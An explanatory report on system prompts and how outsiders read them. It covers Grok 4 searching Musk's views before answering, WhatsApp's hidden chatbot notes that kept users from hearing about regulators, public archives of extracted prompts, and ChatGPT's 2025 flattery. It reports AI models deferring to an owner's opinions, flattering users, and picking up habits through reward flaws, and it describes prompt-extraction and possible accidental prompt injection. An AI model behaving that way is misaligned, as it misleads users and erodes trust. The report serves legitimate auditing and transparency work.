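Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering. In *Grok*, a blog post of July 11, Willison (2025) describes paying for an account and seeing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, noted that his stance could provide context "given his influence", and answered "Israel".

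Willison asked Grok for its prompt and then for the full instructions for its search tool, and got both. Neither text mentioned Musk, although an instruction in the prompt would have been the obvious explanation. One line told Grok not to mention its guidelines unless a user explicitly asked about them, which Willison took as a sign that xAI was not trying to hide anything.

Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. A small change to the question gave this some support. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ran a broader search and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

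TechCrunch suspected that xAI might have designed Grok to consult its founder's politics, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*. The Decoder found in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* that Grok also searched for his views when asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango, which either theory could explain.

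On July 15 xAI gave an explanation very close to Willison's: the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. This explains how the habit could arise without an instruction in the prompt, but it doesn't rule out that something in training encouraged it.

xAI fixed the problem with the prompt all the same. It added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also describes a second fix. Users who asked Grok for its surname had set off a web search, which found the "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok then gave that as its name. xAI told it to distrust outside sources about its own identity. A later auditor who found these lines might suspect that xAI was hiding Musk's influence, when the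 company had added them to reduce it.

As these cases show, bias can get into an answer without a biased prompt. It can come from search results, as in the surname problem, or from the software around the model, which in July supplied instructions that were missing from the public file. It can also come from training. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and Czopek found that the replies included false claims about vaccines, second-hand smoke and Michelle Obama. If any of those claims reached the training data, they would not appear in any version of the prompt.

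The prompt was harder to get from Grok 4 Heavy, the version for customers paying $300 a month. A user reported that it refused to show its instructions, though Babuschkin had written in February that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. He had since deleted that post. Willison first treated the refusal as a deliberate change, then added that it might be a display bug. He also warned that what looked like Heavy's prompt might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by a web search.

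### What a single line can prove

In February Babuschkin told critics that they were "over-indexing" on one employee's mistake. This is a weak defence of the line they objected to, because no surrounding text could make an order to ignore criticism of two named men look neutral. It works better as a general warning about reading prompts.

Quoted alone, the instruction about biased media sounds like an order to distrust journalists. In Grok 4's prompt, it applied when a controversial question required a search, and it came directly after an instruction to look for sources representing all parties to the controversy. A charitable reader could take the two together as ordinary advice on handling opinion pieces. The line about politically incorrect claims also lost part of its meaning when people quoted it without the condition that such claims be well substantiated. Both lines could still be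 harmful in practice, since a model may respond to an instruction's tone and neglect its conditions. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses.

A better audit would therefore run the model with the line and without it. xAI did this privately in July. Outsiders can attempt something similar, because xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub and sells access to Grok for use in other software. The comparison would be imperfect, since xAI seems to add hidden text to Grok in other software too, and the prompts on GitHub may not match the ones running in the product.

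### An experiment with prompts of known content

Researchers avoid some of this uncertainty when they write the system prompt themselves. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the prompt describes the user. They chose 50 descriptions in six categories, based on the personal data that European law especially protects, such as ethnicity, religion, political opinion, health, union membership and sexuality. They tested six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

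In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words on each of the 50 groups, for each of 50 imagined users. Sometimes the system prompt identified the user, for instance as a Christian. Sometimes the user did so in the message. In further conditions the researchers only hinted at the identity through the person's tastes, habits and values. A separate program then scored each description for negative sentiment. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to user $i$, the bias for that group is

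$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}.$$

If the description of centrists scores 0.8 for a socialist reader and 0.1 for a centrist reader, with all other readers in between, then $B_j$ is 0.7. The researchers averaged $B_j$ over all 50 groups and subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive difference means that descriptions varied more with the reader when the identity was in the system prompt.

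| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

The effect was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude described centrists as people who keep an exploitative economy in place. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude wrote that centrists lack courage. When the users stated their own politics in a message, both got roughly the same neutral paragraph.

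The second experiment tested decisions by having the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including loans, disaster aid and organ transplants. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the information that the user was Black was in the user's message, and A, C, B, D when it was in the system prompt. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Gemini also switched to imitating Black American speech in the system prompt version.

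With explicit descriptions, system prompts moved the rankings further from the baseline than user messages did in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. With hints alone, user messages moved them further in the larger models, so the result for decisions is less consistent than the one for descriptions.

When the system prompt identified the user, it also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The user's message contained no such request. Some of the difference may therefore come from this extra instruction, and the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of where the identity was placed. The measure of bias also depends on the two most extreme readers out of 50, so a single odd description can raise it.

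The experiment is still useful for auditing Grok because a line saying who the user is, which would not look like political bias, came with large changes in what the models wrote about other people. The personal details that Rehberger found in Grok's prompt might have a similar effect. xAI publishes its prompts as templates that software fills in before the model receives them, so two users may get different prompts from the same public file.

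Tests of answers alone may well describe what users get, but they do not reveal whether the developers asked for it. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the Washington Post put questions on about 29 sensitive issues to leading chatbots in 2026. In that test, GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of the issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only a left-leaning view 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a right-leaning view alone.

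### What the US government asks vendors to show

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after the "MechaHitler" posts, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

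The system prompt is relevant to that exception because the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), says a vendor may be open about its ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Because these options are joined by "or", a vendor could comply without disclosing the prompt.

The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into buying rules in December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every vendor to provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. System prompts are on an optional list for agencies that decide they need more. OMB is especially interested in prompt instructions for cases where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation.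 Agencies may also ask resellers what prompts they have added to another company's model.

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo does not ban any particular model and mainly requires information. But OMB tells agencies to make compliance with the requirements a condition of payment and to be ready to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

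Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a finished contract clause that requires contractors to provide, on request, "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A description may be enough, so the department might never see the exact wording. The clause also requires advance notice of important changes to safety policies or content moderation, and tests for political bias, including matched pairs of questions where feasible.

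Such a clause probably would not have caught Grok's problems. The July instructions were live for 16 hours, and a vendor cannot give advance notice of a change it did not authorise. A vendor's description might also leave out an instruction to match a post's tone, because that instruction does not sound political. The bias tests look more useful, as long as someone repeats them often enough.

Industry objected for other reasons when the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted its own clause. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said the draft's vague standards made it difficult to implement, 商傳媒 reports. The group wanted vendors to promise only commercially reasonable efforts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft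 and Nvidia still had major objections in August to parts of the draft, including its unbiased AI principles.

GSA issued a version of its AI acquisition policy for immediate use around October 1, before formal rulemaking, and incorporated some of the comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the same principles later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

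None of this gives the public a right to read a prompt, since OMB's memo has vendors send their documents to the agency. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) objects to that secrecy and to letting vendors evaluate themselves. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning OMB that buying Grok violated the president's order. As of March 2026, Grok was still in wide federal use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. OMB asks agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and no later than when they extend them. xAI's government-wide contract, signed in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency, runs for 18 months, so agencies may not have to apply the new terms to it until early 2027. The memo itself expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

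## WhatsApp's support chatbot in 2026: instructions that kept users from hearing about regulators

In October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting people's old posts, messages and personal data, came across instructions to an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. One was not to recommend a privacy regulator to people who could not delete their accounts. Another was not to cite privacy law once a user had mentioned legal action. Redact found the instructions first, whereas people who audited Grok for political bias usually began with a strange answer and looked for the instruction behind it.

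Dan Saltman, Redact's founder, published the finding on October 19 in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (2026), and WIRED reported it the same day. Meta-owned WhatsApp confirmed that it had written the notes for the chatbot that answers messages to WhatsApp Support.

### What WhatsApp told the chatbot

Redact noticed the first hidden text on October 8, then read all 545 pages that WhatsApp's help centre links to. It counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them, or about 15%. The blocks sat near a label in the page code, "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", in which "LLM" stands for large language model (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*). A visitor's browser received the blocks with the rest of the page but did not display them.

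These were hidden prompts, but probably not part of the chatbot's system prompt. The label suggests that WhatsApp's software added each block to the help text it passed to the model. If so, the chatbot received the note about deleting accounts only when it was working from that page.

Most of the blocks were harmless. Some clarified words that users confuse, or explained that refunds for the paid WhatsApp Plus go through the app store. *Chatbot do WhatsApp tinha ordens secretas* (Fonseca, 2026) describes one in which WhatsApp told the chatbot to treat a user's mention of being deaf as background, not as a request for support. Another protected both children and the company by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

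The note on deletion concerned people who had lost their phone or their number. A user can delete a WhatsApp account only from inside the app, on the main phone, with the number still working. Anyone else has to wait for WhatsApp to delete it. According to the visible help text, that happens after 30 days for a deactivated account and generally after 120 days for an inactive one, or 365 days in the US. In the hidden block below that text, WhatsApp told the chatbot to pass on these waiting periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also told the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, and not to recommend using a different phone with an active number.

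The second note was on the page about reporting and blocking, and it applied whenever a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. The chatbot was not to give legal opinions, debate the law or comment on WhatsApp's liability. It was also not to refer to WhatsApp's terms of service, its privacy policy or any other legal document. It was not to refer to privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, Brazil's LGPD and California's CCPA, "including when a user raises them directly". It was to tell such users to consult a qualified legal professional.

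A few other notes were similar but milder. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026), WhatsApp told the chatbot that waiting was "the ONLY correct answer" for someone who had lost their number. When users asked about a report they had made, WhatsApp instructed the chatbot to say that reports are handled internally and not to give further steps or timeframes.

### What WhatsApp tells the same users in its privacy policy

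By contrast, WhatsApp tells users in its European privacy policy, in force since July 2, 2026, that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or any other competent data protection authority. The Hacker News quotes the clause. The Irish regulator takes the lead because an Irish company provides the service in the European region (WhatsApp, 2026).

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who thinks a company has handled their personal data unlawfully can complain to a regulator, which must keep them informed of the progress and outcome. The European Data Protection Board's *I wish to lodge a complaint with a data protection authority* explains that people can choose the authority where they live, where they work, or where the alleged infringement happened. A WhatsApp user who lives in Lisbon can therefore complain to Portugal's regulator.

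So WhatsApp instructed its chatbot not to recommend using a right that the company had told the public about. Read strictly, the deletion note did not stop the chatbot from naming a regulator if a user asked. But a user who didn't know that regulators handle such complaints would have had no reason to ask.

On deletion itself, the notes are closer to the policy. The policy gives users a right to request erasure of their information, but it doesn't promise that support staff will delete an account on demand. WhatsApp says it verifies users with a code sent by text message or phone call. Someone who has lost their number can't receive the code, so the company may have no easy way to tell the owner from an impostor. That could justify refusing to delete the account by hand, but it doesn't justify omitting any mention of the regulator.

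Saltman writes that the only answer a locked-out user got was to wait up to a year. This somewhat overstates the problem for Europeans, who would normally wait 120 days. The 365-day period applies to US users, who generally have no rights under the GDPR.

Neither note took away a right. Cornelißen points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) that the rights to erasure and complaint exist whether or not a chatbot mentions them. The likely harm is that some people never learned of these rights, since few people who have just lost a phone will look for the answer in a privacy policy. Rijo stresses that this would have happened in the place where they had gone for help.

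The instructions may also conflict with Article 12 of the GDPR. When a company does not act on a person's request about their data, it must tell them within a month why it hasn't and that they can complain to a regulator. If a locked-out user asks the chatbot to erase their data and it only advises waiting, WhatsApp arguably owes that user the information it told the chatbot to leave out. This depends on whether a support chat counts as a formal request and whether WhatsApp supplies the information in some other way.

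### Why the text is good evidence

Redact read the notes in the page code, so this was a case of exposure and not extraction. Nobody had to trust a model's account of its own instructions. The dates are also unusually precise:

| Date in October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Redact finds the first notes and copies their wording |
| 9 | The Internet Archive saves the deletion page with its note |
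| 15, 21:40 UTC | Redact finds both notes still in place |
| 18, 02:08 UTC | Redact finds that all 102 blocks have gone |
| 18 | The Internet Archive saves the deletion page without its note |
| 19 | Saltman and WIRED publish |

The archived copies are important because Redact has a commercial interest in the story. Its customers want to delete their data, so an account of a large company making deletion difficult is good advertising. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, has no such interest. WIRED's reporters also checked the archived code themselves, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays WIRED's report. Saltman said that most of the blocks were harmless.

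Only one of the blocks named the support chatbot, so readers of the code could not be certain which AI the others were for until WhatsApp's confirmation settled the question. The Windsurf prompt of 2025 had left a similar doubt, but in that case the company said it did not use the text in its product. WhatsApp made no such claim, and it removed the notes after WIRED contacted it, which would be odd if Redact had made them up.

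The case against WhatsApp is stronger than the one against Grok in May 2025 because the public has both the wording of the instructions and the company's statement of their purpose. xAI admitted to an unauthorised change to Grok but never showed the wording.

For consumer and privacy protection, a written instruction not to mention regulators is useful evidence because it shows that somebody at the company decided on the omission. The chatbot's answers alone cannot show this, since the company can blame an omission on an unpredictable model. The instruction does not show who wrote it or whether a lawyer approved it.

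Redact also checked 300 help pages for Facebook and Instagram, which run on the same system, and found no hidden notes. Meta may not write such notes for those services, or the fault that exposed the WhatsApp notes may have affected only that service.

### WhatsApp's explanation

WhatsApp spokesperson Joshua Breckman told WIRED that a bug had made the text visible and that the company had fixed it. He said the instructions were for the chatbot, not users. He said WhatsApp wanted the instructions to focus on giving people good advice about the app and "not to offer legal advice". Fonseca reports that Breckman also said the company gives users transparent information about their rights.

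The bug explains only why outsiders could read the notes. Breckman did not say that the instructions were a mistake or that WhatsApp had withdrawn them. The company could have taken them off the public pages and kept giving them to the chatbot.

His point about legal advice is a fairly good defence of the second note. A chatbot that argues about liability could mislead users or commit the company to a position. Cornelißen cites a ruling against Google by a regional court in Aachen, Germany, as showing that a chatbot's answer legally counts as its operator's own statement. A company facing that risk has reason to send people to a lawyer. Still, the ban was broader than necessary. Repeating a sentence from a published privacy policy is not a legal opinion. A lawyer also usually costs money, while a complaint to a data protection authority is free.

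The defence is weak when applied to the note on deletion. As Cornelißen argues, telling someone that a responsible authority exists is not legal advice. The note also applied to people who had only lost a phone and hadn't mentioned the law.

A more charitable explanation, which WhatsApp has not offered, is that the chatbot had been sending people to regulators over a problem that would solve itself in a few months, and an employee wrote the note to stop this. The other two prohibitions in the block would fit, since both rule out suggestions that WhatsApp may have considered useless. But the company could have told the chatbot to explain the waiting period first and to mention the regulator if the user was not satisfied. Cornelißen similarly recommends that any support chatbot have a fixed answer, agreed with lawyers, to questions about access, erasure and complaints, instead of a ban.

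### What remains unknown

Nobody outside Meta knows whether the chatbot followed the notes. Redact did not test it while the notes were on the pages, and models do not always follow their instructions. In the Grok case, the public could see the answers and argued over which text had caused them, whereas here only the text is known. Questioning the chatbot now would reveal little about how it behaved in early October, because WhatsApp may have changed its instructions since.

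WhatsApp could probably check what the chatbot told people who were locked out, if it kept the conversations. The company says in its privacy policy that it collects the information people provide when they contact support, as well as data on how they use its support features. A European regulator could demand the same records, because the GDPR lets authorities order a company to hand over information they need for an investigation.

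The notes were on the pages for at least a week, from October 8 until some time between October 15 and 18. WhatsApp did not tell WIRED how long they had been visible before October 8. The bug may have exposed instructions that were already old, so even the exact dates they were visible would not show how long the chatbot had been receiving them.

WhatsApp also did not say whether other companies' chatbots could read the hidden notes. Cornelißen reports that Redact found WhatsApp's server sent them to Google's and Bing's web crawlers. A general chatbot that looked up how to delete a WhatsApp account might therefore have received the prohibition along with the help text and obeyed it. This would be accidental prompt injection, because WhatsApp meant the instruction for its own model, but no one has documented a case.

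If it did happen, it could have affected people who were trying to avoid the company's own support. Many people now use AI to help with this kind of dispute. In June 2026 the Irish regulator reported a surge in complaints as people used AI to write them (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). The commissioners asked people to keep their submissions short.

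No data protection authority appears to have responded publicly to the WhatsApp notes by early December 2026. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on December 4, reports that several technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages and agreed not to after the commission intervened. The statement does not mention support chatbots or hidden instructions. It covers only the use of personal data in training, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the commission is looking into the notes.

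## Public archives of extracted prompts, and what developers learn from them

Redact read WhatsApp's hidden notes for evidence of how the company treats its users. Programmers usually read hidden prompts for a more practical reason, which is to learn what a product can do and how its makers got a model to do it. Many find the text in large public collections on GitHub.

### Three collections

Lucas Valbuena, who calls himself x1xhlol, runs one of the best-known archives, a collection of prompts from software-building tools. Another is system_prompts_leaks, by a user called asgeirtj. A pseudonymous jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, runs a smaller one called CL4R1T4S. GitHub users bookmark projects by starring them, so star counts roughly measure interest.

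| Maintainer | What the collection holds | Stars | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1xhlol | More than 30 tools, including Cursor, Windsurf and Devin | 142,000 (July 2026) | 29 |
| asgeirtj | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and related agents | 70,000 (October 2026) | 25 |
| Pliny | Chatbots and coding tools | 26,000 (undated) | 1 |

The figures come from the software company Augment Code, Context Awesome's directory entry *system_prompts_leaks*, and two pages on beam, a site that tracks AI projects: *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* and *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S*.

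Volunteers get many of the entries by questioning a model and sending in its answer. Other entries come from exposed material, such as the files that asgeirtj's collection gained in October 2026 from the virtual machine, or simulated computer, on which Meta's agent Muse runs. Augment Code notes that Valbuena keeps a separate folder for prompts that companies chose to publish.

The maintainers have different aims. system_prompts_leaks' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists education, research, transparency, comparison between companies and the study of security weaknesses. Pliny's aim is more political. In *CL4R1T4S* (2025), Pliny tells readers that anyone who uses an AI without knowing its system prompt is "talking to a shadow-puppet". Valbuena has a commercial interest, because the popularity of his archive helps his company, ZeroLeaks, which checks start-ups' products for prompt leaks. His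 page advertises ZeroLeaks, and an older copy of x1xhlol's *system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools* adds, "The company is mine, this is NOT a 3rd party AD."

People outside programming use the archives too. Four Signals' *[GitHub Trending] asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* (2026) reports that the Washington Post and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, have drawn on asgeirtj's collection.

### How stale and invented entries get in

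Pliny asks contributors for the model's name and version, but asks for the extraction date only "if known". This matters because companies often change a prompt without changing the model's name. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic updated the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice, and the one for Haiku 4.5 three months after its release. The text in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, mentions a newer model, Opus 5.5. An entry copied when Opus 5 came out would be genuine but out of date. The asgeirtj collection handles this better because it includes extraction dates and a folder for old versions.

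An entry can also be accurate for one session and wrong for another, because many products assemble their prompts from pieces that depend on the task. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026), written with the software firm nilenso, acknowledges that this applies to the extracted prompts it studies. Breunig and his co-author used them anyway because repeated extractions gave consistent results and resembled published examples.

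The *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives two reasons to trust the asgeirtj entries. The first is that independent extractions often match. This is decent evidence for a product known to have a prompt, though Zheng and colleagues' study showed how answers can match even when there is no prompt. The second is that companies rarely comment, which supposedly suggests the texts are real. This is a poor argument, because a company that wants to keep its prompt secret has no reason to correct a false version. The page also acknowledges that a company might detect an extraction attempt and return altered text.

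Public archives can make later extractions less reliable, because a chatbot with web search may find a prompt on GitHub and recite it as its own. Willison suspected this might have happened with Grok 4 Heavy.

Willison's treatment of a doubtful GPT-5 prompt shows how to check one. In August 2025 a user named Tommy Hughes extracted a text that OpenAI seemed to add to requests from outside developers, even when they supplied their own system prompt. It gave the current date and set "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not repeat the extraction, but he found the same odd word in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting without suggesting a number, the answer was about 3 out of 10. The model could also give the date. These checks support the lines about the date and oververbosity, but not the rest of the text.

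### Claude's prompts as reading matter

Claude's prompts are the easiest to study. Anthropic has published the core prompts for its chat apps since August 2024, in an archive that starts with the July 2024 versions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major lab to do this for its chat products, though xAI does too.

When Anthropic published the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it left out the instructions for the models' tools. Pliny extracted a full copy within days. The search instructions alone ran to 6,471 tokens. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison treats the tool instructions as the product's missing manual. He learned that Claude was told to make at least five tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, when a user asked for a "deep dive". He also found a list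 of the code libraries that Claude could use in artifacts, the small web apps it builds inside a chat.

The manual contained at least one mistake. Anthropic told Claude that no other libraries were available, but Willison knew that artifacts also supported Pyodide, which runs Python in a browser. So even a perfectly extracted prompt can mislead a developer about the product.

The full text that reaches a model may be several times longer than the part Anthropic publishes. In June 2026 Pliny the Liberator posted a text of about 120,000 characters in *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*. Copes counted 3,200 words in the published Opus 5 prompt, which is about 20,000 characters. The two figures are for different models, and the length of the full text also depends on which features a user has turned on.

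Having both the published prompt and the extracted search instructions can change how a reader interprets an edit. In September 2026 Anthropic added a long rule against reproducing song lyrics to the published prompt for Fable 5.1. The change came within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company, and Willison doubts that was a coincidence. He may well be right about the timing, but the search instructions that Pliny extracted in May 2025 already barred Claude from quoting lyrics in any form. Anthropic was widening an existing policy, which someone who read only the published prompt would not have known.

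Deletions are harder to interpret. The prompt for Claude 3.7 included instructions to count letters one at a time and to restate a classic puzzle before solving it, in case it had been modified. Anthropic dropped both instructions for Claude 4, and Willison tested whether the new models no longer needed them. Sonnet 4 counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly but got a modified riddle wrong, even after he put the deleted advice back. Anthropic may have removed the puzzle instruction because it didn't help.

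Another deletion turned out to be temporary. Anthropic had told Opus 4.6 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", but removed the instruction for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Willison presumed the new model had lost the habit. In September, Anthropic restored the instruction in Fable 5.1's prompt and added that the words come off as disingenuous. Breunig calls this a hot fix, a quick patch for something Anthropic had failed to train out of the model or had noticed too late.

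Breunig draws a more useful lesson from a change to the search instructions, which he read in asgeirtj's archived copy. Anthropic had told Fable 5 to make one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, it replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as a good answer needs, "and no more". Breunig suspects that the newer models followed the numbers too literally. Developers who had learned in 2025 to get more searches by writing "deep dive" could no longer rely on that.

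To follow such changes, Willison turned Anthropic's archive into a set of files whose history GitHub can display edit by edit. An OpenAI model writes a short summary of each change. He doesn't use Claude for this because its own system prompt might influence its summaries.

Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, but anyone who installs the program can find them in its package. Outsiders could check the JustAsk results against them. A developer can also record what the program sends to Anthropic's servers. Mario Zechner built a tool for this in 2025, and Willison used it to see how Claude Code delegates work. The main agent could start several helpers at once to search a project. Each helper worked alone, returned a single report, and could not edit files. From this, Willison learned why the program used so many tokens. Recording the traffic does not require the model to repeat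 its prompt, so the model cannot make up the text.

### Reading a single instruction

Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which usually mean that somebody once did what the sign forbids. In April 2026 readers noticed an odd instruction in the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI told GPT-5.5 never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless it was clearly relevant. OpenAI had published the file itself, so the text was known to be authentic.

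The ban on mentioning creatures such as goblins and pigeons suggests that the model had probably been bringing them up uninvited. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reached the same conclusion. The ban appeared twice, which suggests that OpenAI found the habit hard to stop. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, summarising an Ars Technica report, points out that the same file's instructions for earlier models did not include the ban. This suggests that the problem was new or had become worse.

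OpenAI then explained the cause, which lets us check these guesses. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), goblins had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers once GPT-5.1 came out the previous November. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate of everything else:

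$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

During training, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's output as training data. The company found the cause only after it had begun training GPT-5.5, so it used an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

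Readers of the prompt were therefore right that OpenAI was correcting a habit, though the habit was not entirely new. Nobody could have worked out from the ban that a reward for nerdiness had caused the habit.

Most conjectures of this kind never get an official answer. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) collects odd lines from coding agents and guesses at the reasons for them, stressing that the guesses are unproven. Cursor, for example, told its model Composer that it was not GPT, Grok, Gemini or Claude. nilenso suspects that Composer builds on an open model that picked up other companies' names in training. Some models in the JustAsk study also named the wrong developer. OpenAI told Codex that its user works on the same computer and doesn't need to be told to save files, probably because the model still answered as if it were in a chat window.

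An instruction can also reveal a tool's limits. Anthropic forbade Claude to use browser storage in artifacts because apps that used it would fail. A programmer who read this in May 2025 learned either to avoid asking for an app that saves data between visits or to copy the code out and run it elsewhere, as Willison does.

Plans for future features are harder to find in a prompt. In the unpublished part of the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told the model never to use a certain marker for voice notes. Willison wondered if the marker was part of a recording feature in the mobile app. Claude's apps now have a voice mode, but the instruction has too little detail to count as a forecast.

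Program code is a better guide to a company's plans than prompts are, though the company may never release what it has built. On March 30, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code that let anyone recover the original source code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the start-up Solayer Labs, found the file, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that it exposed over 512,000 lines of code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes dozens of switches for capabilities that appeared finished but were not yet available to customers. Readers of the code identified two possible features, Kairos and autoDream.

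### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it praise almost anything a user said. Two days later, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the fix and said the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

Willison asked whether anybody had both versions of ChatGPT's prompt. Pliny had extracted them, and Willison put them side by side. In the old version, OpenAI told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe" and adapt to the user's tone. In the new one, OpenAI told it to be honest and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

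OpenAI confirmed that the vibe instruction was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison had at first described the old prompt as the cause, which seemed obvious, especially after McLaughlin's remark, but he later added a correction.

OpenAI's fuller account, published by May 2, attributed the problem to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests and a small user trial looked good. The new prompt was a stopgap, and the company began returning to the previous model on the Monday.

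The comparison correctly showed what OpenAI changed first, days before the company explained itself, but it pointed to the wrong cause. A dated copy of the prompt from a few months earlier would have shown that the vibe instruction wasn't to blame, which is a good reason to record extraction dates. Such instructions can still cause harm. In July 2025 xAI blamed a similar one, to match the tone of a post, for some of Grok's antisemitic replies.

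### What a rival gains

Competitors can read the archives too, and the prompts in them can represent months of trial and error. Willison's *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* quotes Malte Ubl, Vercel's technology chief, responding to a leak from v0, the company's app builder. Ubl said that Vercel had once been "paranoid" about protecting its prompts but had then stopped trying. Without Vercel's tests, models and interface, he said, a prompt is "like getting a broken ASML machine without a manual". (ASML makes the extremely complex machines that print computer chips.) Ubl had an obvious reason to play down the leak, but his view has independent support.

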